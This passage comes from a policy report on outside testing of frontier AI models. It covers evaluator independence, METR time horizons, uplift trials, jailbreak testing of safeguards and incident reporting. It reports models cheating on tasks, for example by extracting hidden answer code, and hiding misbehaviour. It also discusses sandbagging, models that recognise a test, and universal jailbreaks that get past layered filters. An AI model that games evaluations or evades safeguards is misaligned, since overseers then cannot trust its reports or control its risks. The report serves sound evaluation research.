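METR's record can show that one evaluator sometimes contradicts one company, but measuring how much each kind of dependence matters would require comparing evaluators that differ in that dependence. A company could give the same model, documents and amount of time to a consulting firm that charges a fee, a nonprofit that doesn't, and an AI institute. Each would submit its findings to a neutral body before seeing the others'.

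If the paid firm regularly reported fewer problems than the others, the payment could be influencing its reports, or the firm might be less skilled. The company could help tell which by planting a few known faults, such as a group of agents that its monitoring doesn't cover. If a team misses a planted fault, it lacks skill or time, but if it describes the fault in its private report and leaves it out of the public one, it has a problem with independence.

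That last comparison could use reports that already exist. METR wrote private reports for all four companies in its spring assessment, and a trusted reader could compare them with the public version and say whether METR had softened anything important. The companies would have to agree, and they might be more willing if the reader published only a verdict.

State evaluators would not be a perfectly neutral standard. A government that wants its AI industry to succeed may prefer mild findings, and an AI institute usually needs a company's cooperation to see an unreleased model. UK AISI also helps fund METR, so agreement between the two would be weaker evidence than agreement between evaluators with no financial ties.

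Cotra argues that a more basic remedy is to publish the evidence, because nobody can develop safety standards while relying on judgements that others can't examine. Anthropic's reason for its redactions doesn't rule out publishing the redacted material eventually, since information that would help a competitor in November 2026 may be of little use to competitors two years later. Outsiders could still use it then to check whether METR had read the evidence fairly.

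## What can outside capability evaluations show as models advance?

Even an evaluator with no ties to a company must judge danger from a limited number of test runs. A model's success in a fair test is strong evidence that it has an ability. Failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because the testers may not have drawn out its best performance, or the model may have held back. Safety decisions often rest on this weaker evidence, since a company typically justifies a release by arguing that the model can't do something dangerous.

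### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model would let a criminal with modest skills break into a company's network. Combining UK AISI's early account of its methods with the advice in OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The evaluator describes the threat: who the attacker is, what they already know and where they would get stuck. If the attacker is inexperienced, the prompts should be too. UK AISI suggests taking them from records of real novices using AI.
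2. The evaluator picks tasks that stand in for the attack. The model might attack a practice network and look for a "flag" hidden on one of its machines. UK AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly between kinds of cyber work, so a low score on one kind reveals little about the others.
3. For elicitation, the evaluator tries different prompts, settings and perhaps extra training on practice tasks, and keeps the test tasks separate. Tuning the setup on the test itself would exaggerate the model's ability.
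4. The evaluator chooses a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and memory and lets it retry after an error.
5. A budget limits how many tokens, attempts and hours the model can use.
6. Scoring is easy when there is a flag to find. For written answers, UK AISI uses another model to mark against a rubric that experts wrote, and calibrates its marks against those of human experts. It also collects baseline scores from people or other models, because a score of 40% means little alone.
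7. The evaluator reads samples of the runs to check that the scores are valid. The model may have refused the task, or found the answer in its training data or online (contamination). It may have exploited a flaw in the scoring (reward hacking) or deliberately done badly (sandbagging). Some tasks also turn out to be impossible, for instance because a file is missing.
8. The report gives the claim, the setup, the budget and the checks along with the score.

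UK AISI planned to test models in tiers. Automated tests would take a few days, and a worrying result would lead to one or two weeks of manual work, then to several weeks with experts if necessary. This saves time, but a dangerous model that scores low on the quick tests might never get the slower ones. UK AISI listed the reliability of the quick tests as an open question.

### Maximum ability and comparisons between models

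Evaluators who want to show a model's maximum ability, such as "this model can break into a small company's network", need to test it with the best setup a capable attacker would plausibly use. If they want to show that one model is better than another, they need to use the same tasks, scoring and budget for both, even if a custom harness would have helped one of them more.

GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own simulated networks when the harness used compaction, which preserves the relevant facts as a session gets longer. An evaluator who tested two models without compaction could rank them fairly and still underestimate what GPT-5.5 would do for an attacker who used compaction.

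OpenAI now gives outside evaluators advice on getting the best performance from its models, and asks them to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its coding agent. Although the company knows its models best, an evaluator who uses only its setup can't tell whether a better one exists, so it makes sense to try another setup as well and report the higher score.

The token budget can matter as much as the harness. In UK AISI's tests on simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. The result is therefore a lower bound on what the models can do, and an attacker willing to spend more might get further.

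A low success rate can also understate the risk if attempts are cheap. If an attempt costs $80 and one in twenty succeeds, each success costs the attacker $1,600 on average, which a criminal gang could easily afford. This assumes that failed attempts don't alert anyone, which is more realistic for someone searching a copy of a program for flaws than for someone attacking a live network.

### METR's time horizon

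*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the best-known comparison between models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has an even chance of completing, measured by the time a skilled person takes. It reflects how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

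METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it uses the geometric mean of their successful times, an average that gives less weight to one very slow attempt. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

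p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the difference between the logarithms is zero, so p is one half.

An illustrative model has h = 6 hours and b = 0.7. For a 3-hour task, log₂ 6 − log₂ 3 = 1, so p = 1/(1 + e^−0.7), or about 67%. For a 12-hour task, the difference is −1 and p is about 33%.

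| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 89% |
| 1.5 hours | 80% |
| 3 hours | 67% |
| 6 hours | 50% |
| 12 hours | 33% |
| 24 hours | 20% |

The same model has a "6-hour horizon" at 50% reliability but only about an hour and a half at 80%. The 80% figure is more useful to someone who needs dependable work, though an attacker who can keep trying may care more about the 50% figure.

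The 50% chance of success is also an average across tasks of that length, and the odds on individual tasks can be very different. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would have helped mainly with the mixed group.

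### When the model cheats

Reward hacking can greatly change a horizon estimate. GPT-5.4 at first appeared to have a horizon of roughly 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that some successes came from shortcuts the task designers hadn't intended, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, the problem became bad enough to leave METR without a usable number. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates:

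| How METR counted the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these robust. Counting a cheat as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved the task honestly if no shortcut had existed. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the cheats out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

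The cheating is also evidence of ability, because a model that can find a flaw in the test environment has some of the skill it would need to find one in a company's systems. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat, so another evaluator might have recorded a different rate.

METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. METR's own test could not settle the question, so it relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress.

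### How much room the tasks have left

A test can measure a model only if the model fails some of it. The version of the task suite that METR (2026) released in January has 228 tasks. It has few that the latest models could not do, and only 31 that take a person eight hours or longer. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The effect was already visible in Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks. METR's confidence interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

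At this point the data constrain the answer only loosely. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and a model solves 80% of them. The evaluator has to extend the curve past every task in the test to find where it would cross 50%. By the formula, the horizon is 109 hours if b is 0.5, 63 hours if b is 0.7 and 42 hours if b is 1. Small choices in the analysis also matter more at this stage. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its fitting method, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less.

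METR updated its time horizon measure on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s coverage, reported that METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure.

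Models can still improve a lot on the open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On long tasks with a checkable answer, progress continued along the exponential trend. The added tasks should let METR measure longer time horizons than before, but the times humans would need to complete them are estimates. Measuring those times by paying professionals to spend weeks on each task would be slow and expensive.

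*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the horizons to allow for errors in the human times. If those times are consistently wrong by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 6-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 2.6 to 14 hours. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. But the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more trustworthy than the figure for any one model. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would affect the trend.

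However, steady doubling doesn't necessarily mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

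### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks are more clearly defined than most jobs, with full instructions and a clear measure of success. METR compares the models with someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. A person who already knows the code would often be much faster than such a newcomer.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks there is an enormous gap between extrapolated METR horizons and figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. But Naam had to estimate the METR horizons from a different index of AI ability, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. His comparison is better evidence against extrapolating METR's chart than against its measurements of particular models.

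METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also found that agents inside AI companies could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. An agent would need all three to escape its company's control, so a long time horizon on software tasks may overstate the danger of escape. It may be a better guide to the danger that a model will find flaws in software, where success is easy to check.

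### Biology and the need for controlled trials

Evaluators of biological risk want to know how much more a person could do with a model's help, which a test of the model alone can't show. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having abilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1), but not those relevant to making new ones (CB-2).

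Anthropic reached this judgement by running a range of evaluations and comparing the results with those of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The results differed only modestly. Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2, and Anthropic thinks these limit its ability to replace scarce human experts. The company therefore released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models.

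This is a sensible way to decide which safeguards to apply, but it doesn't measure how much the model raises a novice's chance of success. A controlled trial would measure that directly. Researchers would give novices a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills and randomly assign them to use either an AI model or only internet search. UK AISI calls such experiments human uplift studies and uses them to judge what level of model ability should cause concern.

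Small trials can easily be inconclusive. Suppose 50 novices work with AI and 15 succeed, while 50 work without it and 10 succeed. The success rate is 10 percentage points higher with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +27 points. This result is consistent with AI making no difference and with AI more than doubling the success rate. Narrowing the margin of error to 5 points either way would require nearly 600 people in each group, and the company might release a better model before the trial ended.

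METR has tried a similar design on AI research. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

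Comparing a new model with an old one is also useful in biology. If the old model is already public, a company deciding whether to release the new one mainly needs to know how much extra help it would give. But optimizing a script is unusually easy to score, and a similar speed-up may not occur in laboratory work.

### Models that recognise a test

All these results assume that the model performs as well as it can. Apollo Research tested this assumption with GPT-5.5 by making it clear to the model that high scores might lead its developers to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. A model that aimed to avoid these outcomes would have a reason to score badly.

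GPT-5.5 still answered correctly when high scores carried a penalty, scoring 100% on both versions of one test and 99.6% on another. But when Apollo read the model's reasoning, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment evaluation in 52% of the samples with a penalty, and in none of the counterfactual samples. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's behaviour is reassuring, but that its reasoning is grounds for not relying too much on that behaviour. The model may have answered honestly because it had no tendency to hide its ability, or because it recognised a test of honesty.

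Evaluation awareness weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones because a model that suspects a test can hide its abilities. If a model breaks into a well-built practice network without cheating, it has that ability whether or not it suspected a test. If it fails, the evaluator has to consider whether it failed on purpose.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that a model with the ability would pass the test 90% of the time if it tried. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability falls to about 9%. But if a model with the ability would deliberately fail one time in five, the chance after a failure is about 22%. In both cases, a pass would prove that the model has the ability.

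The asymmetry is weaker for tests of behaviour. A model that suspects a scenario is fictional might do something harmful that it would never do to real people, and this could alarm an evaluator too much. But a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test is more dangerous, because nobody would have a reason to stop using it.

In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected this and told METR about it, because more serious tendencies would probably have come to light too. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks evaluators can't use a conventional pre-release test to distinguish a better-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour better, and would need deep access to the company's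 internal systems to do so.

Evaluators can assess a model better when they can read its reasoning as well as its answers. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo this access since GPT-5. The access will remain useful only as long as the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. This is one reason METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train its models to produce reasoning that looks more acceptable.

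### What outsiders add to a company's own tests

A company can run far more tests on its model than an outsider can. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks. Anthropic wrote in the system card that external testing agreed with its own finding that AI had not yet produced a sustained doubling in the company's pace of development. But METR had said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Five tasks could have revealed a large, obvious jump in ability, but they could not independently confirm a statement about the pace of work across a whole company.

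Outsiders add most when they bring something the company doesn't have. METR can measure rival companies' models with the same tasks, which no developer could do for its competitors' unreleased models. Outsiders can also keep their test questions private and choose which failures to investigate. The reviewers who read GPT-5.4's runs rejected successes that an automatic scorer had accepted, which cut the model's estimated time horizon by more than half.

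This advantage shrinks as models outgrow outside tests and evaluators have to rely on the company's information. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, using one of its own tasks and a questionnaire and an interview that Anthropic provided. It referred readers to its later work inside Anthropic for a fuller picture. Outside tests are still worth running because a surprising failure or success can show evaluators where to look, but they increasingly supplement internal evidence on whether AI can automate research.

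*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes some of that internal evidence. Because benchmarks may not reflect how much work AI does, the paper recommends that companies track how researchers divide their time, how much of the research budget goes on computing rather than staff, and how often AI systems try to subvert the controls on them. An outside evaluator could compare these records with the test results.

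Checking predictions against actual use would give better evidence of the value of outside testing. Before a release, the company and an outside evaluator could each predict how well the model will do on a list of real jobs, without seeing each other's answers. Six months later, a third party would compare both forecasts with records of actual use. If outside evaluators were regularly more accurate, or foresaw dangerous abilities that the company had missed, that would show that their tests add something.

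Testing whether evaluators can detect sandbagging requires a different experiment. A company could train some copies of a model to hide a harmless skill, mix them with ordinary copies, and ask evaluators to identify the altered ones. One team would see only the answers, another would also read the reasoning, and a third would examine the model's internals. If only the teams with deeper access identified the altered copies, companies would have a strong reason to grant that access. It would be more worrying if all three teams failed, because deliberate training may well produce cruder hiding than a model would develop by itself.

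## Does outside testing make safeguards stronger?

Once capability evaluations show that a model could help someone cause serious harm, the company needs safeguards that keep that ability from people who would misuse it. Outside testers try to get past these safeguards, and they usually succeed. By December 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak (one attack that works across many harmful requests) in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The tests improve safety only if the company's fixes make the next attack harder.

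### The layers and their costs

Companies place several safeguards in a row, so that one can catch what another misses.

| Layer | What it catches | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, which teaches the model to turn down harmful requests | Plain requests for harmful help | Requests that hide their purpose | The model also refuses some harmless requests |
| Filters, often smaller AI models that check what users send and what the model writes | Harmful material that the main model failed to refuse | Subjects the filter doesn't cover | Computing power, delays and interrupted work |
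| Account monitoring | People who keep probing, or whose purpose shows only over several conversations | Someone who needs a single answer | Staff time and users' privacy |
| Identity checks for sensitive uses | Anonymous users | Approved users with bad intentions, and stolen accounts | Legitimate researchers wait or go without |
| Rapid repair | Further use of an attack that someone has reported | Attacks that nobody reports | A team on call day and night |

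OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company combined such layers for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities, and planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

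OpenAI expected these safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. They can pause legitimate security work, and sometimes long tasks unrelated to security. But safeguards can get stronger without causing more wrongful refusals. In tests reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and also refused fewer harmless ones.

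Some subjects are harder to guard because attackers and defenders ask the same questions. A hospital's security engineer and a criminal may both want to know whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in the hospital's software. A filter based only on the question can't distinguish between them, so companies add identity checks. UK AISI suggests that a subject with fewer innocent uses may be easier to defend without blocking useful work.

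### Why the protection doesn't simply multiply

Suppose attackers send 1,000 harmful requests. Refusal training stops 90% of them, leaving 100. Filters stop 90% of those, leaving 10, and account monitoring stops 90% of the rest, leaving 1. The overall failure rate is the product of the three safeguards' failure rates, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. If 20 of the 1,000 requests use a disguise that defeats all three layers, those 20 get through, along with about one of the other 980, so the true failure rate is about 21 times the calculated rate. An attacker who knows the disguise will use it every time and almost always succeed. UK AISI's universal jailbreaks came close to this. The forbidden information they extracted was about as accurate as what testers could get from a similar model with no safeguards.

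Safeguards are more likely to fail together if they work in similar ways. A filter trained on the same examples as the main model will probably miss some of the same attacks. Account monitoring can be more independent, because it can flag someone who has made hundreds of suspicious attempts even if it misses the one that works.

Adding layers also blocks more harmless requests from ordinary users. If each of the three layers wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, and their mistakes rarely overlap, together they block almost 3%. A service that handles 10 million harmless requests a day would wrongly block nearly 300,000 of them.

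### From a capability threshold to a testable claim

A company's safety framework sets out which abilities require stronger safeguards. The number of companies with such frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI decided that Astra had crossed this threshold, so the framework required safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, during development as well as at release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened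 and tested these safeguards, then judged them sufficient.

"Sufficient" is harder to test than the threshold. A company could make it testable by claiming, for example, that an expert with ordinary access could not find a universal jailbreak for its biology safeguards in 40 hours. Outside testers could check the claim like this:

1. They define the attacker's skill, tools and access. Protection against a curious student is a much weaker claim than protection against a professional team.
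2. They fix the hours, computing budget and number of attempts, and decide in advance what counts as success, such as accurate answers to eight of ten forbidden questions.
3. They attack the whole system as a user would meet it. They may also test single layers to find out which one failed.
4. The company repairs the weaknesses.
5. The testers try the old attack again, then look for a new one with the same budget.

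If the old attack fails in the last step, the company has fixed that particular vulnerability. To find out whether the safeguard as a whole has become harder to bypass, testers have to search for a new attack.

According to OpenAI's playbook, evaluators should use the strongest credible attack within a defined budget, as in capability tests. Testers who try only simple prompts can draw conclusions only about simple prompts. But a test with an unrealistically large budget can exaggerate the danger.

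A model that refuses most harmful requests can still fail if a user tries many times. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, Astra would refuse ten in a row about 41% of the time and Sol about 0.5% of the time. Astra would refuse 50 in a row only about 1% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and a user would also face filters and account monitoring, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the chance of refusing every attempt can fall.

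Comparisons with older models can also make a new model look better than it is. In the system card's fixed jailbreak tests, OpenAI used attacks that other AI models had designed to beat its earlier models, so it expected those models to score worse. Half the attacks came from an attacker model that had played no part in Astra's training, which makes the result more convincing. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapted to the model's answers.

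### What the government institutes found

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the clearest example of repeated testing and repair. From May 2025, UK AISI attacked the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the AI models that monitor for misuse. It also switched off the system that bans accounts so the testers could keep going.

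UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked them again. The teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing its products and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or training its filters further.

Towards the end of testing, UK AISI could still find universal attacks on the full moderation system. But finding them took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing. OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by then.

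The US institute found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Its testers at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After further analysis, they built an attack that worked about half the time. It could have let someone take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

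Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to detect and block jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses they found. In response to one universal jailbreak, it restructured the safeguard to address the whole class of weakness behind the attack. The restructuring is better evidence of lasting improvement than a count of patches, since a patch may stop one attack but not close variants of it.

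The companies wrote both accounts and had an interest in describing the work as a success. NIST, the US standards agency that includes the American institute, confirmed that its research had led to concrete security improvements. But neither company reported how long comparable attacks took before and after the repairs.

### Expert hours as a measure

UK AISI has published how long its testers took to break the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. They broke the older system's safeguards in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. The newer system took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as much expert effort, and required a new attack. The institute expects a novice to need far longer.

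The difference is large, but it comes from only two systems, so it can't establish a general trend. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's work, Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". Attack time depends on who the testers are, what they already know and how much access they have. Getting the model to comply is also easier than getting useful help from it, since its answer may be wrong or too hard for a novice to follow.

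Safeguards on other subjects have improved less. In a summary of the talk, Davies gives attack times of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. UK AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems. In a public competition, a model's capability had almost no relationship to how well it resisted attack (R² = 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). Companies therefore can't count on more capable models to be safer by default. UK AISI thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort companies put into building, testing and deploying them.

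Automation could soon make expert hours a less useful measure. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software does most of the searching, testers will need to report how much computing it used as well as how many hours people worked.

UK AISI also tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 and developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

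The six-hour and seven-hour results concern different subjects, so they can't be compared directly, and the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean a step back. The lack of a retest is a bigger problem. The test clearly found a serious weakness and OpenAI responded, but without a retest outsiders can't tell whether the response worked.

### What public bounties add

A bounty programme pays members of the public for finding ways past a safeguard. Anthropic says its bounties attract many varied reports from a wide pool of people, while specialist teams are better at finding complex, subtle attacks. Bounty hunters might try thousands of approaches that a small government team would not consider. The government testers can work with unprotected models and read the filters' scores, which helps them find out why an attack works.

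An unclaimed bounty is hard to interpret because the safeguard may be strong or the prize may be too small. Suppose the prize is $20,000, and a skilled researcher expects to spend 100 hours on it with a one-in-five chance of winning. The expected pay is $40 an hour, and many such researchers could earn more elsewhere. Companies could make an unclaimed bounty more informative by publishing how many people took part, how long they spent and how experienced they were.

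A bounty also helps only if the company can act on the reports. OpenAI has a round-the-clock rapid-response programme and tests new models against jailbreaks found in earlier testing. Without such retesting, a later update could reintroduce a vulnerability that the company had already paid someone to find.

### Anthropic's release pause

Dario Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause will last until Anthropic has better systems for flagging harmful use, according to Crossmap News (2026, *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models*).

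In the same essay, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next frontier model, which is separate from the pause. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the delay doesn't affect the availability of current models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

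Anthropic held back new models on the principle behind safety frameworks that a company shouldn't release an ability it can't yet guard. The decision is also sobering because the government institutes had been testing Anthropic's filters since at least 2025, and the company had repaired them repeatedly, yet it still didn't consider them good enough for the public release of its next models. Pausing general release also doesn't address the dangers of internal deployment.

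Calling the new filters "better" is vague. Anthropic could end the pause more credibly if it published how much expert effort the filters should withstand and how many harmless requests they may wrongly block, and asked an AI institute to test those claims. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether people can misuse a model depends partly on how its developer tests the safeguards, and he wants legislation to cover testing and auditing.

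### Models that anyone can download

Most of these layers don't work on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Users can cheaply train away the refusals and run the models without filters. The developer can't ban those users or repair copies they already have. Davies's summary describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

Outside testing of an open-weight model is therefore most useful before release, when the developer can still change the model or decide not to publish it. Developers can build one safeguard into the weights themselves by removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 UK AISI reported that this worked well and selectively for open-weight protein models, but might not survive further training by someone determined to restore the missing knowledge.

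Open-weight models also limit how long safeguards on closed models remain useful. In July 2026 UK AISI found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stays the same, strong safeguards on a closed model with dangerous cyber abilities might still give defenders four to seven months to find and fix security flaws before attackers can get similar abilities from an open model.

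### Does repeated failure mean the process works?

Optimists can point out that security researchers find flaws in ordinary software all the time, and nobody concludes that they should stop looking. They can argue that the institutes' discoveries likewise show that the process works, because companies learned of the weaknesses from people who wanted them fixed. The 2025 work with OpenAI and Anthropic's redesign both support this view.

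A pessimist can reply that testers keep getting past the safeguards, and that an attacker needs to succeed only once. Software developers can often find and correct the faulty line of code, but a company that trains a model to refuse harmful requests disguised in one way may leave it vulnerable to countless other disguises.

How much the improvements matter depends on the attacker. Most novices couldn't find an attack that takes an expert seven hours, but a hostile government easily could. If an expert publishes the attack, novices can use it too, and then how quickly the company fixes the flaw matters more than how hard the attack was to find. For example, an attack that takes seven hours to find and works for a month is more dangerous than one that takes three hours to find and works for a day.

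On the published evidence, testing and repair have made biological safeguards at the best-defended companies considerably harder to beat, though not secure against experts. The evidence for cyber safeguards is much weaker, partly because UK AISI couldn't complete the GPT-5.5 retest. Better records of repair and retesting would help to decide between the two readings:

- how long each confirmed attack kept working after the testers reported it
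- whether it worked again after a later update
- how much effort a new attack took under the same conditions
- whether the new attack exploited the same underlying weakness
- how many harmless requests the system refused before and after the repair.

Suppose testers needed 7 hours to break a safeguard, then 20 after one round of repairs and 60 after the next, each time through an unrelated weakness. This would be evidence that outside testing makes safeguards stronger, provided that wrongful refusals didn't rise sharply. Times of 7, 8 and 6 hours, with variations on one attack, would suggest that it doesn't. Testers also learn from each round, which could hide real improvement. To allow for this, a company could randomly assign testers of similar skill to the old and new versions, without letting them share results.

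Outsiders might contribute little even to a clear improvement, because companies also test their own safeguards. OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of internal and external testing across three campaigns for its biological safeguards. To measure what outsiders add, an internal team and an outside team could test the same version and record their findings separately. If the outsiders found 12 weaknesses and the internal team had also found nine of them, the outsiders would have added three, though those three might be the most serious.

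Retesting requires continued access, which AI institutes can't take for granted. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that neither company would give UK AISI its new models to test. UK AISI did later test GPT-6.2 Astra, which beat the institute's hardest simulated network, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026). But that test measured the model's hacking ability, so it couldn't show whether OpenAI had fixed the weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards. Companies could avoid such gaps by agreeing, before testing begins, to give testers access again to check the fixes.

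## Do companies report incidents without being compelled?

When a safeguard fails in real use, or an agent does something nobody authorised, the company running the model is usually the first to know and may be the only one. In 2026 OpenAI published much more about its incidents than California law required. But its largest disclosure was about a break-in that the victim had already announced, and OpenAI's staff had been seeing warning signs for almost two months without recognising what they meant.

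### What a reporting system has to settle

Anyone designing a reporting system has to decide what counts as an incident. If only deaths and huge losses count, reports will arrive too late to prevent them. If every odd action by an agent counts, a regulator could receive thousands of reports a week and miss the serious ones. The designer also has to decide who must report (the developer, its customers, evaluators or individual employees), who receives the reports, and how soon they are due. A deadline of a few days gives others an early warning, but the company may not yet understand what happened, so some systems use a short notice first and a full report later.

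It is harder to decide what happens to a report afterwards. Publishing it helps other companies learn, but may also show attackers a weakness. If a regulator or court can use the report to punish the company, its lawyers will advise it to write as little as possible.

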